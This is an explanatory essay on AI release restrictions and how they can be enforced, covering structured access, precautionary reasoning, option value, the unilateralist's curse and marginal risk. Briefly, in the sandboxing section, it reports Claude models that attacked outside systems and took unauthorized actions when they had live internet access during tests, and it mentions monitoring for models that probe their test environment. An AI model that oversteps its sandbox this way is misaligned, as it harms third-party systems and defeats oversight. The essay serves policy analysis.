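# Restricting the release of dangerous AI systems, and whether the restrictions can be enforced

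## What it means to release an AI system

A release restriction is a rule that limits who may use an AI model, in what form, or with what connections to the outside world. Companies write these rules for their own models, and governments have begun to write them for companies. The rules often take effect before a model has harmed anyone, based on tests of what it can do. What they can control depends on what a model is and how people are given access to it.

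### The basic terms

A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer or a piece of working code. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions that programmers write line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the outputs are good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in files that are easy to copy, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

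A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the best that exist at the time, so a model that qualified two years ago may no longer qualify now.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a released model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are in the model's weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Others operate around the model, such as filters that check questions and answers, or monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. A filter on the developer's servers has no effect on a copy of the model running elsewhere. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Developers have made jailbreaks harder, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

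If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, a company that maintains a web browser could use it to find and fix the holes in its own product. A criminal could use it to find the same holes and exploit them, so the developer has to think hard about who gets to use the model.

### Four steps from closed to open

AI systems can be released to different degrees, although people often argue as if a model were either open or closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed systems to fully open ones, where anyone can download the weights, training data and code. One of the levels, staged release, is really a way of moving along this range, because the developer releases the system in steps and watches for problems between them. Four positions on the range matter most for restrictions.

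| Position | Who can use the model | Who can watch the use | Can the developer take access back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer | Staff and the company's own automated systems | The developer | Yes |
| Selected partners | People or organisations the developer has picked | The developer, if it hosts the model | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Hosted access for everyone | Anyone who can get an account | The developer or its hosting company | Yes |
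| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the files and suitable hardware | Whoever runs the copy | No |

A company may already be using a model it has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as use exclusively within the organisation that developed the system. Models used this way often have fewer safeguards and more permissions than released ones. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. They may also let an internal model change experimental code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Outsiders have no user complaints, independent tests or press reviews of these models, so they depend on what the company discloses.

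A model can be both released and internally deployed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work in the lab, such as AI research or evaluating other models, even when customers can use it too.

This end of the range has become more important as the gap between internal and public models has grown. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the two American developers hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The flaw-finding model is an example. Engineers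 can use it to find flaws in the company's own code, but an employee with a grudge could use it to find flaws in somebody else's, and the first evidence would probably be in logs that only the company can read.

A developer can release a system only to partners it selects. It could offer the flaw-finder to the makers of operating systems and browsers, so that they can repair their products before anyone else has the tool. If the partners use the model through accounts on the developer's servers, the developer can close an account at any time. The weak point is that, as Solaiman notes, the developer cannot fully monitor whether someone at a partner shares a password or a screen with an unauthorised colleague.

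Sending partners the weights is much riskier, because one forwarded copy is enough to give the model to people the developer did not select. Developers also need good security if they plan to hold the weights back until a later stage. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights afterwards. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

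Hosted access for everyone includes chatbots and the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software can send requests to the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) without giving them the weights. The provider keeps considerable control in all these cases. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do: monitor usage, cap the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model.

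That control is difficult to apply to the flaw-finder, because a request to find security flaws in a piece of code may read the same whether it comes from the code's maintainer or from someone planning to break into it. Some attackers will get through. But if a new jailbreak starts to circulate, the provider can change its filters for every user at once and search its records for accounts that used it.

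A developer can't enforce its safeguards on a downloaded copy of a model's weights. Someone with a copy of a model that finds software flaws can train it to stop refusing harmful requests and run it against a hospital's network without the developer seeing. Websites that distribute models can take the files down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove existing copies.

The cost of hardware limits who can run the largest open models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end chips, costing about $200,000 upfront, not including servers. But smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, could run on a personal computer. Hardware costs are a poor substitute for a restriction, because the developer does not set them and cannot raise them later or impose them only on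 criminals.

### What a developer can take back

Release options differ most sharply in whether the weights leave the developer's control. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that people can use without ever seeing the file. Shevlane compares the second kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building and that the building's owner can cancel.

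He calls this arrangement structured access, and it needs two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be technical, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or procedural, such as vetting customers before they get an account. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version without the use controls. A developer that publishes the weights gives up modification and reproduction controls, so users can remove the use controls if they choose.

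The order of decisions matters because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They conclude that developers should set the warning levels in their tests lower for a model they plan to publish, because they will have few ways to correct a mistake after release. While a developer waits, however, researchers and small firms go without the model. Releasing it later solves that problem, at least for anyone who can still use the model by then.

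Even hosted access is only partly reversible. Closing an account stops new requests, but the user keeps the answers already received. A partner that used the flaw-finding system for one week may have a list of unrepaired holes in widely used software, which stays dangerous until someone fixes them.

Theft can also put a model's weights in outside hands without any decision to release them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The developer of a "closed" model therefore intends to keep its weights private, but whether they stay private depends on the developer's security.

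### Internet access is a separate setting

None of the four positions determines what the model itself can access. A customer needs the internet to talk to a hosted chatbot, but the chatbot can browse websites or send emails only if the developer gives it those tools. Limiting a system's ability to affect the outside world, for instance by cutting off its internet access, is called sandboxing.

An unreleased model can be connected to the internet, sometimes by accident. In 2026 a misconfiguration gave Anthropic's Claude models access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although the test instructions described a simulation without internet access. One of them, an internal research model, attacked outside systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic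 usually adds at general release. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected a Claude model to the live internet, and that model also took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The reverse combination is common. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a computer with no internet connection. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open weights, for places where internet access is unreliable or data must stay on the premises. On an isolated computer, a model that finds software flaws can still study code that its user has copied there, but it cannot attack a live website by itself. A person would have to transfer its findings to a connected computer.

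A developer can restrict what a model connects to without changing who can use it. In October 2026, Anthropic restricted internet access for its internal evaluations (Twin Cities News Talk, *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues*, 2026). This did not change which customers could use which model.

### The parts of a restriction

A complete restriction has a test that triggers it, a limit, a condition or date for lifting the limit, and a penalty for breaking it. Actual restrictions often leave out one of these parts.

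Restrictions usually take effect at a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards or not be released. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the safety policies of AI companies as nested if-then commitments. A model that crosses a lower threshold may be limited to verified users, while one that crosses a higher threshold may be withheld from the public, as Anthropic's Mythos model was because of its hacking ability.

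Developers can limit who uses a model, how users access it, or what it can connect to. Some lift these limits on a schedule, as OpenAI did when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Others wait for an event, such as when the flaws a model has found are fixed. Solaiman found no standard time frame for staged releases and observed that serious research on a model's effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

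A full rule for an AI model that finds software flaws might restrict its use if it can break into current versions of widely used software in testing. Only the organisations that maintain such software could then use the model, through hosted accounts, for 90 days or until they have repaired the flaws it found. An organisation that shared its login would lose its account.

The penalty falls only on the partner, so this restriction is less complete than it looks. If the developer opens the model to everyone on day 30, it faces no penalty. Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. It is therefore worth checking who must follow a restriction, as well as what it forbids.

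### When a restriction is enforceable

A restriction is enforceable if someone can detect breaches, someone has the power to act on them, and the people it is meant to stop do not get the capability another way. A lawyer would probably count only the first two conditions. The third matters because the purpose of restricting a dangerous model is to keep a capability from certain people, and a rule can fail to do that even if everyone obeys it.

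Breaches are easiest to detect when the developer runs the model and wants to catch them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that looks for models probing their test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It is much harder for outsiders to detect a breach by the developer. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires companies to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that it has no mechanism for independent verification. If a company broke its own rule on internal use of the flaw-finder, the state would mostly have to rely on the company or a whistleblower to report it.

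Detecting misuse of a released model achieves little if the developer has no power to stop it. Meta published its Llama models under a licence that prohibited military use, but it could only object to violations, not switch off the copies. Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case to show how weak licence terms are.

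A capability's substitutes are the other ways to get it, which are a rival's model, a stolen copy, or independent development. A substitute can make a restriction ineffective, as happened in a small case in 2019. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code that it needed to produce text. Shevlane explains that the model was useless without that code, but users who found replacement code online could use it fully.

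Whether a substitute for a restricted AI system is available depends on who wants it. A hostile intelligence service may be able to build or steal a system that finds security flaws, while a small-time fraudster has to wait for someone to publish one. So the same restriction can be enforceable against the fraudster but useless against the intelligence service.

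## Why restrict a release before harm is proved

A company that withholds a model before it has hurt anyone gives up likely benefits to avoid a harm that may never happen. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. The model could cause severe harm.
2. Nobody could reverse some of that harm.
3. Tests before release cannot settle whether the model is dangerous.
4. Waiting will bring better evidence.

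A model that finds flaws in software easily meets the first premise, since a criminal could use it to shut down a hospital's computers. It also meets the second, because patients could die while the system was down, and restoring the hospital's records from a backup wouldn't undo those deaths.

The third premise is true because a test proves more when a model succeeds than when it fails. If the model breaks into a practice network, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, a later user may still succeed by prompting it better or connecting it to better tools.

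The fourth premise gets the least attention, and it can easily be false. If nobody tests the model or repairs a flaw during a month of waiting, that month only delays the release.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on whether the harm that waiting is likely to prevent outweighs what people lose while they wait. Much of the dispute about early restrictions is about this comparison and who has to supply the evidence for it.

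### How much evidence is enough

Environmental lawyers have argued about the same problem for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that governments should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces the principle to German environmental policy in the 1970s and counts at least fourteen international documents that contain some version of it. The versions differ so much that two people who both endorse the principle may disagree about what to do in almost any actual case.

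The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein accepts this version and calls it a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand unambiguous evidence of harm. Under it, a developer whose model did alarmingly well on a hacking test couldn't argue against restrictions just because no hospital had been attacked yet. But the developer could still release the model if the available precautions weren't cost-effective.

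A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists adopted a stronger version of the precautionary principle in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, rather than on the public. Under this version, an AI developer would have to show that its model was safe. Sunstein points out that how demanding this is depends on what counts as proof. If the developer must show that the model poses no appreciable risk, probably no developer of a general-purpose model could do so, because nobody can test every use.

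Sunstein borrows a finer classification from *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, by the legal scholar Richard Stewart (2002). The first four rows of the table below are Stewart's versions. The last is a narrower principle that Sunstein later proposed for catastrophes only. The right-hand column applies each one to the model that finds software flaws.

| Version | The rule | What the developer would have to do |
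|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion (weak) | Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation | Accept that limits may come before proof, though no particular limit follows |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Release only versions that are clearly worse at hacking than the level that worries testers |
| Best available technology | Use the best controls, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Release with the strongest safeguards that exist |
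| Prohibitory (strong) | Ban the activity, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Withhold the model until it can show this |
| Catastrophe-only | Take precautions against the worst case when it would be catastrophic | Guard against an attack on a national power grid, and treat ordinary fraud in the ordinary way |

AI companies' capability thresholds combine several of these rules. A threshold that triggers stronger safeguards resembles the best-technology rule, while one that requires a company to withhold a model resembles the prohibitory rule, except that it applies only to models above a certain level of ability.

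Sunstein's main objection to the strong version is that it gives no direction, because it forbids any step that might cause serious harm, and doing nothing might cause serious harm too. A country that bans nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn more coal. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones, a problem known as drug lag. In another of his examples, US Navy exercises may injure marine mammals, but suspending the exercises might leave the country less ready to defend itself.

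A strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, also forbids both releasing and withholding the flaw-finding model. Criminals may use it against hospitals if the developer releases it, but withholding it leaves hospitals running software with flaws that the model would have found and that an attacker may find by other means. In practice, people avoid this contradiction by considering only one of the risks, usually the one from the new technology.

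Sachs gives a reasonable defense of the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. The paper argues that the principle is meant to make firms research the risks of their products before harm occurs, and that it allows some risk and leaves room for trade-offs. This suits AI well, because the developer has the model, the test results and the money, while outsiders often have none of them. But it only works if the developer can count the harms of delay in its proof. A sensible burden of proof would require the developer to show that releasing now is better than the realistic alternatives, such as testing for another month or giving the model to software maintainers first, without having to prove that release is harmless.

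Stewart also rejects the strong versions. He holds that uncertainty by itself does not justify precaution, but that regulators should consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of getting more information before a risky activity goes ahead. The value of more information can be calculated.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to value a delay before an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that the owner can clear for farming now or later. The owner knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because it may contain valuable genetic information. Clearing it now can't be undone. An owner who waits can find out whether the forest contains that information, and can still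 clear it if it doesn't. The option value of waiting is how much more the owner can expect to gain this way than by committing today to the better of two choices, clearing the forest or keeping it permanently.

A developer with a new model has a similar choice. Suppose the model is safe with probability 0.9, and releasing it gains 100 if it is safe and loses 500 if it is not. The expected value of releasing now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so a developer that had to choose today between releasing the model and never releasing it should release it.

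Now suppose the developer can wait for a test, and that the delay reduces the gain from a safe model from 100 to 90. If the test catches every dangerous model, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, because the developer releases the model if it is safe and loses nothing if it isn't. That is 41 more than releasing now, and the difference is the option value. If the test catches no dangerous models, waiting is worth only 81 − 50 = 31, because the developer takes the same risk as before, but later.

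For tests in between, waiting is worth 31 plus 50 times the catch rate, the share of dangerous models the test catches. Waiting and immediate release are equally good at a catch rate of 18%, so even a fairly bad test can justify a delay if it raises few false alarms. A test that catches half of dangerous models stops being worth the wait once it blocks about a fifth of safe ones.

The calculation applies even to a developer that isn't especially cautious. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that option value does not depend on risk aversion. It does require that the decision maker learn something by waiting and be free to act on it afterwards. A developer that holds a model back for six months without testing it loses time and gains no option value. The same is true of one that runs excellent tests after promising investors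 that it will launch whatever the results.

Being able to recall a model can make immediate release the better choice. If a recall would cap the loss at 50, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is more than waiting is worth even with a perfect test. With these figures, immediate release is better whenever a recall can keep the loss below 90. This is a strong argument for hosted access over published weights, though a provider can only recall a model in time if it notices the harm soon enough.

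The example can also account for the objection that delay leads to deaths and weakens defence. These harms count towards the loss from waiting, which the example set at 10. If people are dying because they lack the model, or attackers are already using flaws that it would find, the right figure may be much higher. A perfect test is worth waiting for only while the loss from delay is less than about 56 of the 100. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. Waiting avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but the planet warms in the meantime, so both acting and waiting have irreversible effects.

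Nobody knows the real figures for an AI model. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. Similarly, a developer would probably do better to improve its estimates of how likely and how bad the harm is than to refine its calculation of option value.

### Very small chances of very large harms

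The same figures show why people worry that precaution could justify anything. With a possible loss of 500, waiting for a perfect test makes sense only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2%. With a possible loss of 50,000, the chance need only be above about 0.02%. If somebody claims that the loss would be unlimited, any chance above zero is enough, and the developer should never release anything without a test.

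Sunstein thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, but that a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion chance makes no sense unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. He also describes probability neglect, the tendency to think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is.

Yet in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) he defends precautions against worst cases, even unlikely ones, when the outcome could be catastrophic. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe whose probability is low. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. In some cases, which economists call uncertainty, nobody can assign probabilities at all.

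The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise forms of the precautionary principle are inconsistent with other criteria for good decisions. Rush Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends the result to cases without known probabilities, so the difficulty remains even when the principle is used in place of expected values because the odds are unknowable.

A better safeguard is to ask what evidence there is that the disaster could happen. Sunstein assumes some threshold of scientific plausibility even for the strong version. A test in which the flaw-finding model broke into current hospital software would meet such a threshold, but a story in which it somehow starts a war would not. Anyone who would withhold the model because of a one-in-a-million chance that it causes a catastrophe must also count a one-in-a-million chance that it prevents one as a reason to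 release it.

### When any one of several developers can release

The calculations so far have been for a single developer deciding whether to release a model. If several developers have similar models, any one of them can decide for all by releasing its own. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that harmful actions are too likely in such situations, even when everyone involved means well.

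Suppose that ten developers each have a flaw-finding model, that releasing one would do more harm than good, and that each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 40%. With twenty developers, it would be about 64%. If N developers each make the mistake with probability p, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

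This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the person who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much. Here, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the one that acts. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

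The 40% figure assumes that the developers err independently. Real AI companies use similar tests and read each other's results, so their errors probably overlap. That lowers the chance that at least one of them is wrong but raises the chance that they all are. However, the well-meaning developers in the example have no financial stake, whereas a company that expects to profit from a release has a reason to find it safe.

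Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a careful developer reason like a sensible bidder at an auction, and ask what the release would be worth if every other developer had considered it and decided against it. In a version of their model where estimates are typically off by one unit, a developer should release only if it expects a benefit of more than 0.54 units when there are two developers, or more than 1 unit when there are four. Developers can apply this rule without talking to each other, but they need some idea of how many others could make the release.

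They could also share their evidence, but a detailed account of why a model is dangerous may itself be dangerous to share. Or they could follow a law or the result of a vote, even if they privately disagree. Neither a law nor a vote is a complete solution. If every country has its own law, the most permissive country decides for the rest. And a vote among companies able to release such a model may lean towards release, because it leaves out any company that thought building one was too risky.

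Giving everyone a veto would be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any member of a group can block a good action. If ten agencies each have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, and one rejection is enough to stop it, they will block about 40% of safe models. A majority vote avoids both biases better than giving each member a veto or letting any member act alone.

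Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to this deference, which is that people who defied the majority are responsible for much of what we now call progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* supports this objection, and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote among everyone affected might have favoured Ellsberg.

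Neither side has counted how often people who act alone turn out to be right. But the unilateralist's curse matters most when one release is enough to cause the damage and nobody can reverse it, and this is much more true of published weights than of a hosted service. The curse also means that if nine cautious developers withhold a capability, they may only delay it until a tenth makes it available.

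### When information is the danger

Withholding a model doesn't withhold everything people could learn from it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the kinds he describes apply directly to a restricted model.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a list of the unrepaired holes that the flaw-finding model has found in a web browser. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. If a developer announces that its model can break into browsers, rivals learn that such a model is possible and worth trying to build. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that people could already have found. An attacker has thousands of programs to choose from, so a press release that mentions one of them saves the attacker a lot of searching.

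A developer that explains why it is withholding a model gives away part of what it wants to protect. But if it says nothing, outsiders can't judge whether the restriction is justified. Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A sensible compromise is to publish what kind of ability worried the testers and how they measured it, but to keep working attacks and the names of vulnerable products private until someone has fixed the products.

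Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. He also warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes mainly from their access to secrets.

This applies especially to AI companies. A developer that withholds the flaw-finding model can still use it and offer it to favoured customers. The restriction may keep the model away from criminals while giving the company an advantage over its competitors and perhaps over governments. Letting outside experts check the evidence would help, and so would an end date that the company can extend only by giving new reasons. But someone still has to choose who gets access in the meantime, which gives them power even when the danger is real.

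A developer can create a hazard before release, when it makes the discovery. Bostrom considers a country that is far ahead in military technology and keeps inventing better weapons. Its designs eventually leak, and it faces its own inventions in the next war. He suggests that such a country might be safer if it slowed down. A developer with that worry about AI would have to restrict what it builds, because restricting what it releases would come too late.

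### A ban until scientists agree

The strongest precautionary proposal about AI to attract wide support came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. On October 22, 2025, it published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

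The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that many leading companies aim to build it within a decade. The possible harms it lists range from people losing their economic role, freedom and control over events to national security risks and human extinction. It also acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. One of its stated aims is to make the growing opposition to a race for superintelligence common knowledge.

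The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The signatures are good evidence that people with opposing politics share the worry, but they can't show how likely the harm is.

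This is a strong, prohibitory version of the precautionary principle, applied to only one potentially catastrophic technology. It is stricter than any release restriction because it would also stop a company from building superintelligence for its own use. That makes sense if the danger is that people lose control of the system, because a developer could lose control of it without releasing it, and a recall would not help if the system could prevent one.

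The distinction between tools and superintelligence is the statement's best answer to the objection that people would die because of the delay. Hospitals could keep using AI to find drugs during the ban. Whether this answer works depends on how far useful tools can improve before the ban covers them. If the best drug-finding system is also a more capable general-purpose model, a strict ban would prevent some cures from being found, and a loose one might not stop superintelligence.

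The condition for lifting the ban is also a problem. Scientists might agree that superintelligence was safe if they could study systems close to it, but building those systems is part of what worries the signatories. A pause would bring better evidence only if safety research continued on weaker models and taught researchers something about stronger ones. Otherwise, the ban would become permanent by default. Some signatories might think that was the right result, given what they believe is at stake.

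The statement is only a sentence long, so it doesn't specify which body would decide when scientists agree, how to measure public support, or what penalty a company or country would face for going ahead anyway.

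## Whom a restriction delays

Withholding a dangerous model does less to stop people who have a substitute, such as a rival's model, so its value depends on who lacks a substitute. Option-value calculations overstate the effect on people who have one, because they treat the model's harm as avoided if the developer never releases it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea as the basis of a method for judging open-weight releases. An analyst first names the attackers and their method, describes how serious the threat is without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then gives the evidence that open models make the threat worse, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the analysis's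 assumptions.

Kapoor and his co-authors checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six couldn't establish by themselves that open models had added any risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

With this method, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made such images much easier to produce than older software had. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used free tools for such searches for years and defenders could use the new models too.

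That second finding, about the models of early 2024, rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since become the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Applying the 2024 result to a current model requires redoing the analysis.

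### Many small steps

Marginal risk is relative to a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The choice matters a great deal, but AI developers don't consistently say which baseline they use.

Suppose that criminals carry out 100 serious attacks on hospitals a year, and that a regulator allows any release that raises the number by less than 5%. A developer releases a model that finds software flaws, and attacks rise to 104. The next model adds another 4%, and the regulator allows it too, because it compares the model with a world that already has the first. After twenty such releases, all permitted, there are about 219 attacks a year. A regulator that measured each model against the original 100 would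 have stopped the second release.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that minor risks could accumulate and lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. In his post *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger points out that a developer can pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies each adding 1% risk in a month together add 10%. He also argues that a laboratory with a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic would not become acceptable because a second laboratory was just as careless.

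A commenter on the post gave an example with three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and its system has a 10% chance of being safe. The total risk of catastrophe is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Each developer could truthfully say that its own withdrawal would hardly help, although the risk would disappear if all three withdrew.

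The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it can forbid releases that add no risk. If a model with a given ability is already free to download, withholding another one disadvantages users and protects nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that moving baselines may allow "risk creep", but adds that fixed ones could handicap a developer whose rivals take less care.

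Several companies have written this reply into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred to their competitors' models in a similar way. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

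Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can confirm this, since developers find it hard enough to measure their own models and cannot see all of a rival's safeguards. A rival's model also has to be a real substitute. A criminal may not know that it exists or may find it hard to run. Someone who has both models may also be able to do more harm than with either alone. Some harms grow with the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms additional people.

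Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether restricting a particular model would help. It does not show whether the total danger is acceptable, so somebody has to track that as well. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk for a more modest purpose, to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. They reserve the most intensive testing and monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, which are the least likely to have a substitute.

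### Who gets a substitute first

A single figure for marginal risk hides the fact that some people find substitutes much faster than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model with three groups of people:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as a hostile state or a well-funded criminal organisation, can look for substitutes. They may steal weights, distil a hosted model (train their own on its outputs), buy access through intermediaries, or use a foreign model.
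- Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get. The small-time fraudster belongs here.
- Distributed defenders are the many independent people and organisations that protect software, from a volunteer who maintains a code library to a hospital's IT staff.

The developer chooses among four policies. It can keep the model under controlled access, through hosting or vetting. It can give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with almost none. Safeguards on published weights deter some opportunists, but sophisticated adversaries can remove them, and they hinder legitimate users.

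Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each get an adequate substitute at a random time. Commey gives each group a constant rate of success, written λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. Access sooner counts for more than access later, and the discount rate, written ρ, sets how much more. A group's expected discounted access under restriction is then

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

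A group that had the model from the first day would have 1/ρ, or about 2.86 at the paper's discount rate of 0.35 a year. The table applies the formula to the paper's baseline rates.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | Discounted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 2.09 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 1.90 |

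Compared with immediate release, the restriction removes 27% of the adversaries' access and 33% of the defenders'. It delays both groups, but on average it delays the defenders more. This happens whenever adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders do, whatever the discount rate. At the substitution rates used here, the defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

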